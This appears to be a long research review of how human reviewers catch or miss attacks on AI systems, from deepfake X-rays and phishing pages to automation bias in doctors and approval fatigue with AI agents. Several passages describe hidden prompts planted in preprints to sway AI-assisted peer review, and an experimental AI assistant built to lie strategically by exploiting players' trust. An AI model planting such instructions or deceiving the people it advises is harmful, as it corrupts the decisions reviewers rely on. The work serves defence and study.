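Once the radiologists knew that some images were artificial, they told the ones made with ChatGPT from their real counterparts with an average accuracy of 75 percent, where guessing would give 50. Individual scores ranged from 58 to 92 percent and were unrelated to years of experience. The radiologists also read the images for clinical findings, and JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that their diagnostic accuracy was about 92 percent on both real and artificial images.

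An attacker who wants to change a particular patient's diagnosis would more likely start from a real X-ray than invent a whole image, and that makes the result harder to spot. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 artificial ones made with recent OpenAI and Google models. The radiologists identified 56.1 percent of the images generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0 percent of those generated from a description and a healthy person's X-ray. They mistook 7.6 percent of the real images for artificial ones.

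The radiologists then saw each image of the second type that they had missed, this time next to a real X-ray showing the same disease, and picked out the artificial one 82 percent of the time. They knew that exactly one of the two was fake, which makes the task much easier, but the improvement suggests that the flaws were visible to someone with a real X-ray for comparison. Nobody had to make a diagnosis, as in the mammogram study, and four-fifths of the images were artificial, so the detection rates don't apply to ordinary work.

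Detection rates also go out of date as generators improve. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, 32 gastroenterologists recognised every image from an older type of generator as AI-generated, but only 22.7 percent of those from a diffusion model, the type behind many recent image generators. The study used only four images of each type, but a hospital that tested its staff on older forgeries could still easily overestimate their ability to spot newer ones.

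### Web pages made to get past a filter

Phishing pages imitate a bank or a shop to steal visitors' passwords. A filter examines the page first, and if it finds nothing wrong, the visitor then decides whether to trust the page. Altering a page to get past the filter is of little use if the change makes the visitor realize the page is fake.

For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) obtained real phishing pages that a security company's image-based detector had not blocked because its confidence was too low. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others. Most of the pages the company supplied were badly made, but the researchers deliberately included both good and bad imitations, so an average across the selection would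 be a poor guide to how often people are fooled online. The researchers suggest that defenders first fix the detector's mistakes on the pages that also fool people.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) added the comparison the previous study lacked. Half of its 470 participants saw ordinary phishing pages mixed with genuine ones, and the other half saw phishing pages that had got past a detector. Three of the four alterations the researchers made themselves left the pages about as deceptive as ordinary phishing. People noticed the fourth, added typing errors, significantly more often. They tended to overlook much larger visual changes, such as a new background, so the size of a change was a poor predictor of whether people would notice it.

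Real evasive pages collected from the web were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages. Some attackers evidently make their pages less convincing when they alter them to get past the filter. People who said they often visited a company's site were worse at recognising fake pages for that company, perhaps because they were overconfident.

The two teams disagree about whether to tell participants what the study is about. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell them, because people who expect phishing are less likely to fall for it. Yuan and colleagues object that uninformed participants may give unreliable answers, and accept that their own figures reflect people's best performance. The informed condition is probably closer to the situation of a reviewer whose job is to look for fraud, and the uninformed one to that of a radiologist or someone checking a bank balance.

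### Altered text

Text is harder than an image to alter unnoticed, because no change to a word is as small as changing a pixel by one part in 255. A common attack replaces a few words with near-synonyms until the model changes its answer. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested nine such attacks on film and business reviews with 378 people. Participants knew that a program might have replaced some words, and they judged 60.3 percent of the altered texts to be computer-altered.

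The alterations also changed what some texts meant. Participants gave the original label to 71.9 percent of the altered texts, compared with 88.8 percent of the untouched ones. For two of the attacks, the figure was only 55.4 percent, close to chance. If a positive review reads as negative to a person after it has been altered, it isn't clear that the model is wrong to label it negative.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing text attacks are impractical where people are involved, but that seems too strong for all nine attacks, since people understood the reviews altered by four of them about as well as the originals. A tired moderator who isn't looking for swapped words might also let through an awkward sentence that a participant in this study would have flagged. Still, the results show that a success rate measured on the model alone includes many texts that a reader would find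 strange or understand differently from the original.

More recent work has found the opposite mismatch, in which people read the text correctly and the machine doesn't. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) reports harmful messages that over 86 percent of people recognised but that automated moderation systems, many of them built on language models, flagged less than 1 percent of the time. A human moderator would catch most of these messages if she saw them, so the attack depends on the software not sending them to her.

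### Text that only the machine reads

The attacker can also hide content from the person while keeping it readable by the machine. In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, such as to give only a positive review, were meant for any language model that might help assess the paper.

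A referee who checks a report that she asked a language model to draft is a reviewer in a human-in-the-loop system. She may look carefully at the manuscript and still see nothing wrong. A PDF file stores the words of a page along with instructions for drawing them, including their colour and size. The referee sees the drawn page, but software that prepares the file for a language model often extracts the words and discards the instructions, so a sentence that is invisible on the page reaches the model as ordinary text.

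Earlier, f(x) and h(x) were the model's and the person's answers to the same input. Here the referee judges x, but the model's draft is f(x + s), where s is the hidden text. Sharper eyesight or training with examples won't help her notice s unless the software also shows her the text the model received.

A referee can still check the model's draft review against the paper. If she has read the paper closely and found a serious flaw, a glowing draft that doesn't mention it should bother her. But a paper's quality is partly a matter of opinion, and a referee who uses a model to save time may not have read closely enough to object. The attack would work best on the referees who rely on the model most. The manuscripts show only that authors tried the attack, not that it got any paper a better review.

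Some authors defended the instructions as a trap for referees who broke the rules by using AI. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Zhicheng Lin (2025) examined 18 manuscripts containing hidden instructions and rejected that defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. Anyone who only wanted to catch a referee could have told the model to include a harmless, unusual phrase in its review.

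The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest, drew the same distinction in a statement in July 2025. It called a hidden instruction misconduct if the author meant it to obtain a favourable review, but accepted hidden instructions that only detect the use of a language model. ICML had forbidden its referees to write reviews with language models that year, but it held that the ban didn't excuse the authors, just as offering a bribe is wrong even when the referee isn't allowed to take it. The organisers had found a handful of cases among papers they had already accepted. With the conference about a week away, they didn't revoke the acceptances, but they reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board.

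The following year, ICML's organisers used the method themselves, hiding instructions in the submitted manuscripts that would make a language model leave recognisable phrases in its review. They caught several hundred referees using language models after agreeing not to, and rejected almost 500 papers that those referees had submitted.

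## Does seeing the model's answer weaken the reviewer's own judgement?

When a model misses a tumour that a radiologist can see, she protects the patient only if she sticks to her own reading. The relevant measure is her error rate on the cases the model gets wrong, since her overall error rate doesn't show how often she will do this.

### Two checks that each miss 20 percent

Suppose a model misses 20 of every 100 tumours, and a radiologist reading alone also misses 20 of every 100. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she misses a fifth of the 20 that the model missed, so four tumours get past both checks. If she misses exactly the same tumours as the model, all 20 get past and her reading adds nothing. The general rule is

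P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(radiologist misses, given that the model missed).

With these numbers the last term is 0.2 if the errors are independent and 1 if they coincide completely.

A model and the radiologist checking it can make the same error for two reasons. A faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for both to detect, so both may miss it even if she never sees the model's answer. The answer may also influence her, by changing her mind or by making her search less carefully. An attacker can make the model miss a large, obvious tumour that a radiologist reading alone would hardly ever overlook. Because such a tumour is easy for her to see, whether she catches the error depends mostly on how much the model's answer influences her.

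### Wrong advice on mammograms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without a model's advice. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later they judged them again with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was wrong on 28 of them.

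On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they used the software. If these rates applied to the model above, which misses 20 of every 100 tumours, an unaided radiologist would also miss about 6 of those 20, and a radiologist who could see the software's output would miss about 12.

The software's false alarms had no such effect. The readers correctly cleared 21 percent of the 14 healthy mammograms it had wrongly marked when they worked alone, and 39 percent when they used the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, where the software gave its marks suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the software, and only two did with it. The low scores may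 have reassured the readers.

Both results involve fewer recalls in the second round. All the readers worked unaided first, so the design can't rule out that they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. Eye tracking gives some support for an effect of the software. Readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers it had missed (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47), and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that their search behaviour changed only on cases where the software was wrong.

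An earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. For each mammogram, the researchers chose a category and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

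| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences overstate the harm done by the wrong suggestions. The study compared readings made with right and wrong advice but included no unaided readings, so part of each gap is the help that a right suggestion gave. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the press release that gives the group sizes, notes that a BI-RADS category isn't a diagnosis. A radiologist could choose the wrong category and still send the woman for the right tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was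 simulated.

Experience seems to help most against false alarms. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than the other two groups. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

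The readers in the study by Taib and colleagues were experienced, but they still missed many more cancers when the software missed them. One likely reason is that a false alarm shows a reader where to look, so an expert can examine the spot and dismiss it, whereas she gets no such pointer when the software misses a cancer. The groups were very small, but if the pattern holds, experience protects less against an attacker who wants a tumour missed than against one who wants a healthy woman recalled.

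### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

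Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with the altered advice.

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the altered cases was about 29 points, twice the overall gap. As in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, part of the gap reflects the benefit of good advice, since no group worked without the model. The trial did not report results by doctors' experience. Its design resembles an attack in which someone alters a model's advice before the doctor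 reads it, and the results suggest that a course on AI isn't enough to protect doctors.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, planted errors in the advice of a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The trial was testing a warning display and gave the errors to all 72 doctors, so it can't show how much harm the errors did.

A larger experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, with help from a model that was right about 79 percent of the time. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the model was wrong, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the doctors resilient.

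However, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one is no less accurate than before, so the result can't show how often doctors followed the model's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the doctors. A participant counted as deferential if they got cases right only when the model did. But that definition includes anyone who ignored the model and couldn't diagnose the two or three cases it got wrong. Some of the difference between students and doctors may therefore reflect skill.

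Some participants made a diagnosis before they saw the model's answer, and others saw the answer first. The share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when the answer came first with a written explanation. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, perhaps because the model they deferred to was usually right.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how a model could gradually weaken a reviewer's judgement. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to step in when it fails. They also cite research linking extended use of AI to reduced vigilance and critical thinking. Experiments with a few dozen cases per person can't measure this effect, so they may understate the problem for a radiologist who uses a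 model every day for years.

### Do honest explanations help?

Deceptive explanations can win people's trust. Xu and colleagues tested whether honest ones help people spot a model's wrong answers. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. The model was right on ten and wrong on two. Everyone saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the model's answer.

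| Shown with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Confidence and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Confidence and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Confidence and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

GPT-4V received the model's answer and gave reasons for it, even when the answer was wrong. Nobody had told it to deceive. In one case it justified a false melanoma diagnosis by describing a harmless mole as asymmetrical.

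Compared with showing confidence alone, adding the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the model was wrong. On these figures, the explanation improves average accuracy if the model is right more than about 58 percent of the time. Most deployed models presumably are, so the explanation would look helpful in an ordinary evaluation. But an attacker who fools the model makes it wrong on every case that matters to the attack, and on those cases the explanation lowers accuracy.

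*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on tasks where people and the model were about equally accurate. Participants recruited online judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the model 84 percent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time.

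Bansal and colleagues found that adding an explanation, by highlighting the words that had most influenced the model, did not significantly change accuracy on the beer reviews, which was 88 percent with highlighting and 89 percent without. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the model's answer raised accuracy by 5 percent even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the model less. This is somewhat encouraging for a reviewer facing an attack on an obvious tumour, where the model's mistake would also be easy to see. But the participants learned whether they were right immediately after each answer, while a radiologist may wait months to find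 out.

Studies of medical users also disagree. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students, in which correct explanations brought no significant improvement over no explanation and misleading ones reduced accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a more favourable result for radiologists given GPT-4's advice with its natural errors left in. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw either a single diagnosis with little or no reason or five possible diagnoses with short justifications.

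### Explanations of a fooled model's answers

The models in those experiments made mistakes without being attacked. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) deliberately fooled a classifier and studied explanations of its answers. They perturbed ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 77.31 to 7.96 percent. Five online workers then saw each picture with the classifier's new label and said whether the label was relevant.

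The workers agreed with 22.01 percent of the labels when they saw the whole image. In a second test, held three days apart from the first, workers saw only the eight regions that the explanation tool LIME ranked as most important for the label, and agreement rose to 30.80 percent. Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce the impact of adversarial examples, because people find more of the model's answers acceptable.

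If a system relies on a reviewer to catch errors, higher agreement with a fooled model could be a problem, depending on why people agreed. Sometimes the marked regions drew attention to an object that was in the picture, such as a tripod. ImageNet gives each photograph one official label even if it shows several things, so a label can count as an error and still be partly right. In other cases, with labels such as "torch" and "honeycomb", the visible fragments looked like something that was not in the picture.

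Stock and Cisse describe both effects and treat both as mitigation. But in the second, people accepted a wrong label because they could no longer see the context that would have shown it was wrong. The percentages don't show how much each effect contributed, or what would happen with an ordinary heat map, which leaves the whole image visible. A radiologist can look beyond a highlighted patch of tissue, although the highlight may lead her to stop there.

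In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) showed 160 participants natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that a model confidently gets wrong although people find them easy. Participants saw the whole picture but not the model's answer, and had to predict which of two labels the model would give. They were given no explanation, a saliency map, example images, or both a map and examples.

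Without an explanation, people tended to assume that the model would classify an image as they did. Folke and colleagues' regression implies that a typical participant then predicted the model's wrong answer on only about 26 percent of the adversarial images. This rose to about 49 percent with saliency maps, 35 percent with examples and 47 percent with both. On ordinary pictures that the model classified correctly, every kind of explanation made predictions less accurate, but saliency maps lowered accuracy only slightly, from about 97 to 95 percent.

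The maps evidently carried some information about the model's mistakes, since people became better at anticipating errors without becoming much more suspicious of correct answers. Folke and colleagues suggest that the maps showed when the model was attending to strange features. But people with maps did no better than chance on the adversarial images. A reviewer also has a different task, because she already sees the model's answer and has to decide whether it is right. Nobody had tampered with these maps, whereas an attacker can make a map look reasonable.

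### Worse than the better of the two

In many experiments, people working with a model do better than people alone but worse than the model alone. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, the model alone 87.0 percent, and people with the model 74.6 percent.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

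Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Improvements over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, because those experiments may differ from the others in other ways too.

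A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that people trusted the AI too much. In the hotel experiment, the model was usually right, so people must have lost accuracy by rejecting many of its correct answers. We therefore can't tell from these averages whether a reviewer is useful against attacks. A hospital's radiologists may be less accurate than its model on ordinary images but far more accurate on images that an attacker has altered to fool the model, so their results on ordinary images don't show that they should stop overruling it.

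The 2024 finding that combinations of people and AI do well when the people are stronger may not mean that a reviewer would overrule a model under attack. In those experiments the AI was weaker on the task as a whole, which people had some chance to notice. An attack may affect only a few images, and the model's good record on the others gives the reviewer a reason to trust it on the attacked ones too.

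### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, have since argued that explanations help people make better decisions when they make the model's answer easy to verify. Finding a way through a maze, for example, may take several minutes, but anyone can trace a proposed route in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, without having to trust whoever drew it.

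Many of the explanations in these experiments don't work like that. A highlighted sentence of praise in a beer review shows only that the review contains some praise. The review may end with a complaint, and a reader has to read all of it to find out. The highlight makes the answer "positive" more convincing without making it much easier to check. Step-by-step medical reasoning may be easier to check because a radiologist can compare individual steps with the image and the patient's notes. This could explain the good result with GPT-4.

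*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a model when its output is harder to verify independently. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that methods for verifying answers are a more reliable basis for trust than explanations.

An attacker can also do less with a false explanation when the reviewer can easily check it. A radiologist can examine a spot the model has marked as suspicious, and a skilled one will often see that it is harmless. But she can check the answer "normal" only by searching all four images herself, which takes about as much work as reading them without the model.

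## How do repeated attacks change a reviewer's trust?

A reviewer who notices a model make an obvious mistake will probably check its next answers more carefully. If an attacker makes the model miss a large tumour and the radiologist sees it anyway, that attack fails, and the next one on the same radiologist becomes harder. Fan and colleagues describe this as a self-limiting loop in their 2025 position paper, because people who notice errors trust the model less and follow it less often, so later attacks affect fewer decisions. After a run of correct answers, however, people check less carefully and may miss a serious error.

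Repeated attacks lower a reviewer's trust only if the reviewer finds out about the errors. When the model and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the radiologist may not hear of it until the patient's next screening, and until then has no reason to trust the model less.

### A simple model of trust

Fan and colleagues express the loop as a formula. The reviewer has a reliance score R, a running average of how well the model has seemed to perform:

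new R = α × old R + (1 − α) × D

D is a score for the model's latest performance, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. The person follows the model as long as R stays at or above a threshold, and takes over when R falls below it. The full version also includes the person's self-confidence and the risk, complexity and urgency of the task.

In the simplest case, suppose there are ten tasks, on which the person working alone has an error rate of 0.1 and the model has an error rate of 0.2. An attack always causes an error if the person is following the model. The person trusts the model at first but permanently stops trusting it after one attack.

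With no attack, the person follows the model throughout and the average error is 0.20. An attack on the first task gives

(1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19,

and an attack on the last task gives

(9 × 0.2 + 1) / 10 = 0.28.

The early attack lowers the total number of expected errors because it makes the person stop following the model, which is the less accurate of the two. It adds 0.8 expected errors on the first task, where the model would have been wrong a fifth of the time anyway, but removes 0.1 on each of the other nine. With nine tasks instead of ten, the total would not change. The late attack also adds 0.8 expected errors, but it removes none because no tasks follow it.

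Putting the same numbers into Fan and colleagues' formulas for two attacks gives the rest of this table.

| Tasks attacked | What happens | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The person follows the model throughout | 0.20 |
| First | The person takes over from the second task | 0.19 |
| Last | The person follows the model throughout | 0.28 |
| First two | The person has taken over before the second attack | 0.19 |
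| Last two | The person takes over for the last task | 0.27 |
| First and last | Both attacks succeed, if trust returns in between | 0.29 to 0.35 |

Two attacks at the end do slightly less damage than one, because the first puts the person on guard for the second. The bottom row drops the assumption that trust never returns, and its range depends on how soon the person starts following the model again.

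Fan and colleagues then simulated ten tasks with up to ten attacks, using the same error rates. The most damaging schedule used only two attacks. With more than two, the average error levelled off or fell, because the simulated person had stopped following the model. Among schedules with two attacks, attacking the first and last tasks did the most damage, and attacking consecutive tasks did the least.

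They also varied three settings. Errors fell when either the model or the person was more accurate, and the person's accuracy made more difference. Errors also fell when the threshold was higher, meaning the person required a better record before following the model. But this measure counts every wrong decision, including those that would have happened without an attack. A person who is right only 20 percent of the time, the lowest value they tried, will make many mistakes even if no one attacks the model.

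This is a simulation with assumed behaviour, and no people took part. Some of the assumptions also conflict. The analysis on paper uses a low α, so that people react mainly to the latest result, but the simulation sets α at 0.8. In the comparison of two-attack schedules, R starts at 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and an attacked task scores 0.3. Without the other factors, one attack then brings R to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70,

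which is exactly the threshold, so the person would go on following the model. With α at 0.2, R would drop to 0.40 and the person would take over at once. The sensitivity tests did not vary α. The general idea that frequent, visible attacks undermine themselves seems plausible, but we shouldn't read much into the finding that two is the most damaging number.

### Attacks meant to destroy trust

Losing trust in the model helped the person in the ten-task example because she was more accurate than the model. If her error rate is instead 0.3 and the model's is still 0.2, an attack on the first task gives an average error of (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.37, compared with 0.28 for an attack on the last. The attack on the first task raises the average error by 0.17 compared with no attack, with 0.08 coming from the attacked task and 0.09 from the other nine. An attacker might therefore try to do harm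 by making people stop trusting a good model.

Lu, Li and colleagues studied this kind of attacker in an experiment with 225 online workers (*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, 2023). Each participant identified the birds in 26 photographs, choosing from nine kinds, with help from a model that was right on 96 percent of test images. They gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own.

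The researchers perturbed five of the first 16 photographs so that the model got them wrong. They left the last ten unchanged and used them to measure how much people still relied on the model, which was right on all ten. They chose the photographs to attack at random for some participants, and for others they chose ones on which people tend to be confident. They counted a photograph as one of these if most people in an earlier test with 179 participants had given the same answer.

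Participants agreed with the model significantly less often on the last ten photographs if the earlier attacks had targeted high-confidence photographs. They also reported trusting it less, though that difference was borderline (p = 0.07). Participants were never told the right answers, so they had to judge the model by what they already knew. They could see that it was wrong when it labeled an obvious gull a sparrow, but not when they were unsure of the bird themselves. It made no clear difference whether the false label was a random species or the one the model rated least similar to the real bird.

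The timing of the attacks had a small effect, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in how often people agreed with the model. It had no significant effect on how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing, which is a more direct measure of the model's influence. Every participant experienced five attacks, so the experiment can compare timings but can't measure how much the attacks reduced trust.

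The last ten photographs were unaltered, but participants got the bird wrong whenever they rejected the model's answer. Similarly, a radiologist might dismiss a correct alert because the software made several silly mistakes the week before. A measure that counts only attacked cases would miss that harm.

Lu and colleagues also designed a method for deciding when the benefit of an attack outweighs its downsides, such as the risk of exposure. It builds on the model in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023), which treats trust as a hidden state that changes from task to task and affects whether a person accepts the next answer. The attacker estimates that state from the person's earlier decisions. In simulations, the method did about as well as constant attacks when the downsides were small, and about as well as no attacks when they were large.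 When they were moderate, it did better than every simpler strategy.

However, Lu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people. In one test, the simulated people followed the same kind of trust model that the method uses, fitted to data from the bird experiment, which presumably made them easier to predict than real people. In the other, they followed acceptance rates that the researchers had made up for two types of people, one sceptical of AI and one willing to rely on it.

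### An adversarial assistant in a team

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested an attacker who wants to keep people's trust and misuse it. They had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and talked it over. Each player then divided points among the three players and the assistant, and the team scored the points placed on whoever was right. Players saw the correct answer at the end of every round.

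In the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. In the other 15 rounds, it predicted how the players would divide their points and used that prediction to choose whether to give a wrong answer. When it did, it gave the same wrong answer as the player who had been most accurate so far, a tactic similar to human error confirmation.

Thirteen teams played with an assistant that used a small neural network to make its predictions, and their scores fell significantly below those of the first ten rounds. The other 12 teams had an assistant that used a formula from research on trust, and their scores fell too, but not significantly (p = 0.12). Players gave fewer points to the assistant's answers as the game went on, most clearly when it used the neural network. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done significant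 harm.

The teams did not learn to give more points to their best player or fewer to their worst. Distrusting a bad adviser is less useful if people don't know whom to trust instead. This may also apply to a clinic where two radiologists disagree and neither trusts the software any more.

The drop in scores doesn't show how much the assistant's timing mattered, because no team played with an assistant that was wrong just as often but at random, or with an honest one for all 25 rounds. Teams might have played worse later for other reasons, although they chose about the same mix of easy and hard questions throughout. The game gave players immediate feedback, which few reviewers get. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the damage may be greater where feedback is slow. But their attacker needed to know who had been right in each round, so slow feedback would also make its predictions harder.

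Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) published a later version at a machine learning conference. It still reports that both kinds of assistant harmed the teams, but it rates the trust formula more highly, describing it as not far behind the neural network at predicting how players judged one another. In the 2025 version, the formula predicted how players divided their points less accurately than assuming equal shares did.

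A change in the assistant's behaviour may be easier to recognise from a record of several rounds than from a single answer. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, gave language models records of these games without the trivia questions. The best models told adversarial stretches from helpful ones about 82 percent of the time when they saw five or ten rounds, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they saw only one round, models without extra training judged every assistant helpful. The adversarial rounds always came last, though, so the models may partly have been recognising the later stages of a game.

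### When nobody gives the right answers

In the 2026 study of misleading explanations, 30 of the 40 answers were wrong, yet average trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 on the seven-point scale. Using a statistical model, Fan and colleagues estimated a decline of 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 over the session. People rated each answer mainly on its own merits, and whether the previous answer was right or wrong had no measurable effect. Participants rated the answers without learning which were correct, so many of the errors may not have lowered their trust in the AI.

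Participants' trust in AI in general also changed little. About 10 percent went from "somewhat trust" to neutral during the session, and about 11 percent went the other way.

Fan and colleagues report a much steeper decline after a series of "detected attacks". Mean trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one detection and nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. But they counted an attack as detected when the participant gave it a trust rating of 3 or less. A participant with ten detections in a row had therefore just given ten low ratings, and was likely to give another anyway. The figures therefore can't show that noticing attacks caused the loss of trust.

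### Approval fatigue

People can also stop checking without trusting the system more. This is a particular problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and ask a person to approve some of those steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper reviews other research and reports no experiment of its own.

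In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful with these decisions over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were rushed. The paper suggests that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not necessarily because they trust the agent more. If so, the self-limiting loop may not protect these reviewers, because a visible error gives them a reason to trust the agent less without making them less tired or giving them more time.

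Many people avoid approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, which some people do because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on their files. These figures don't show how often approval fails, since people have little reason to report when it works.

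In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 requests (40.3 percent) for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They stopped more than half of these actions, so asking them was useful. The approval rate doesn't show whether they became less careful with repetition or had failed to recognise the problem from the start.

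Experience seems to change how people supervise agents, and not only for the worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic, which suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. This gives some support to the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, an objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt. The measurements don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments, so they don't settle the matter.

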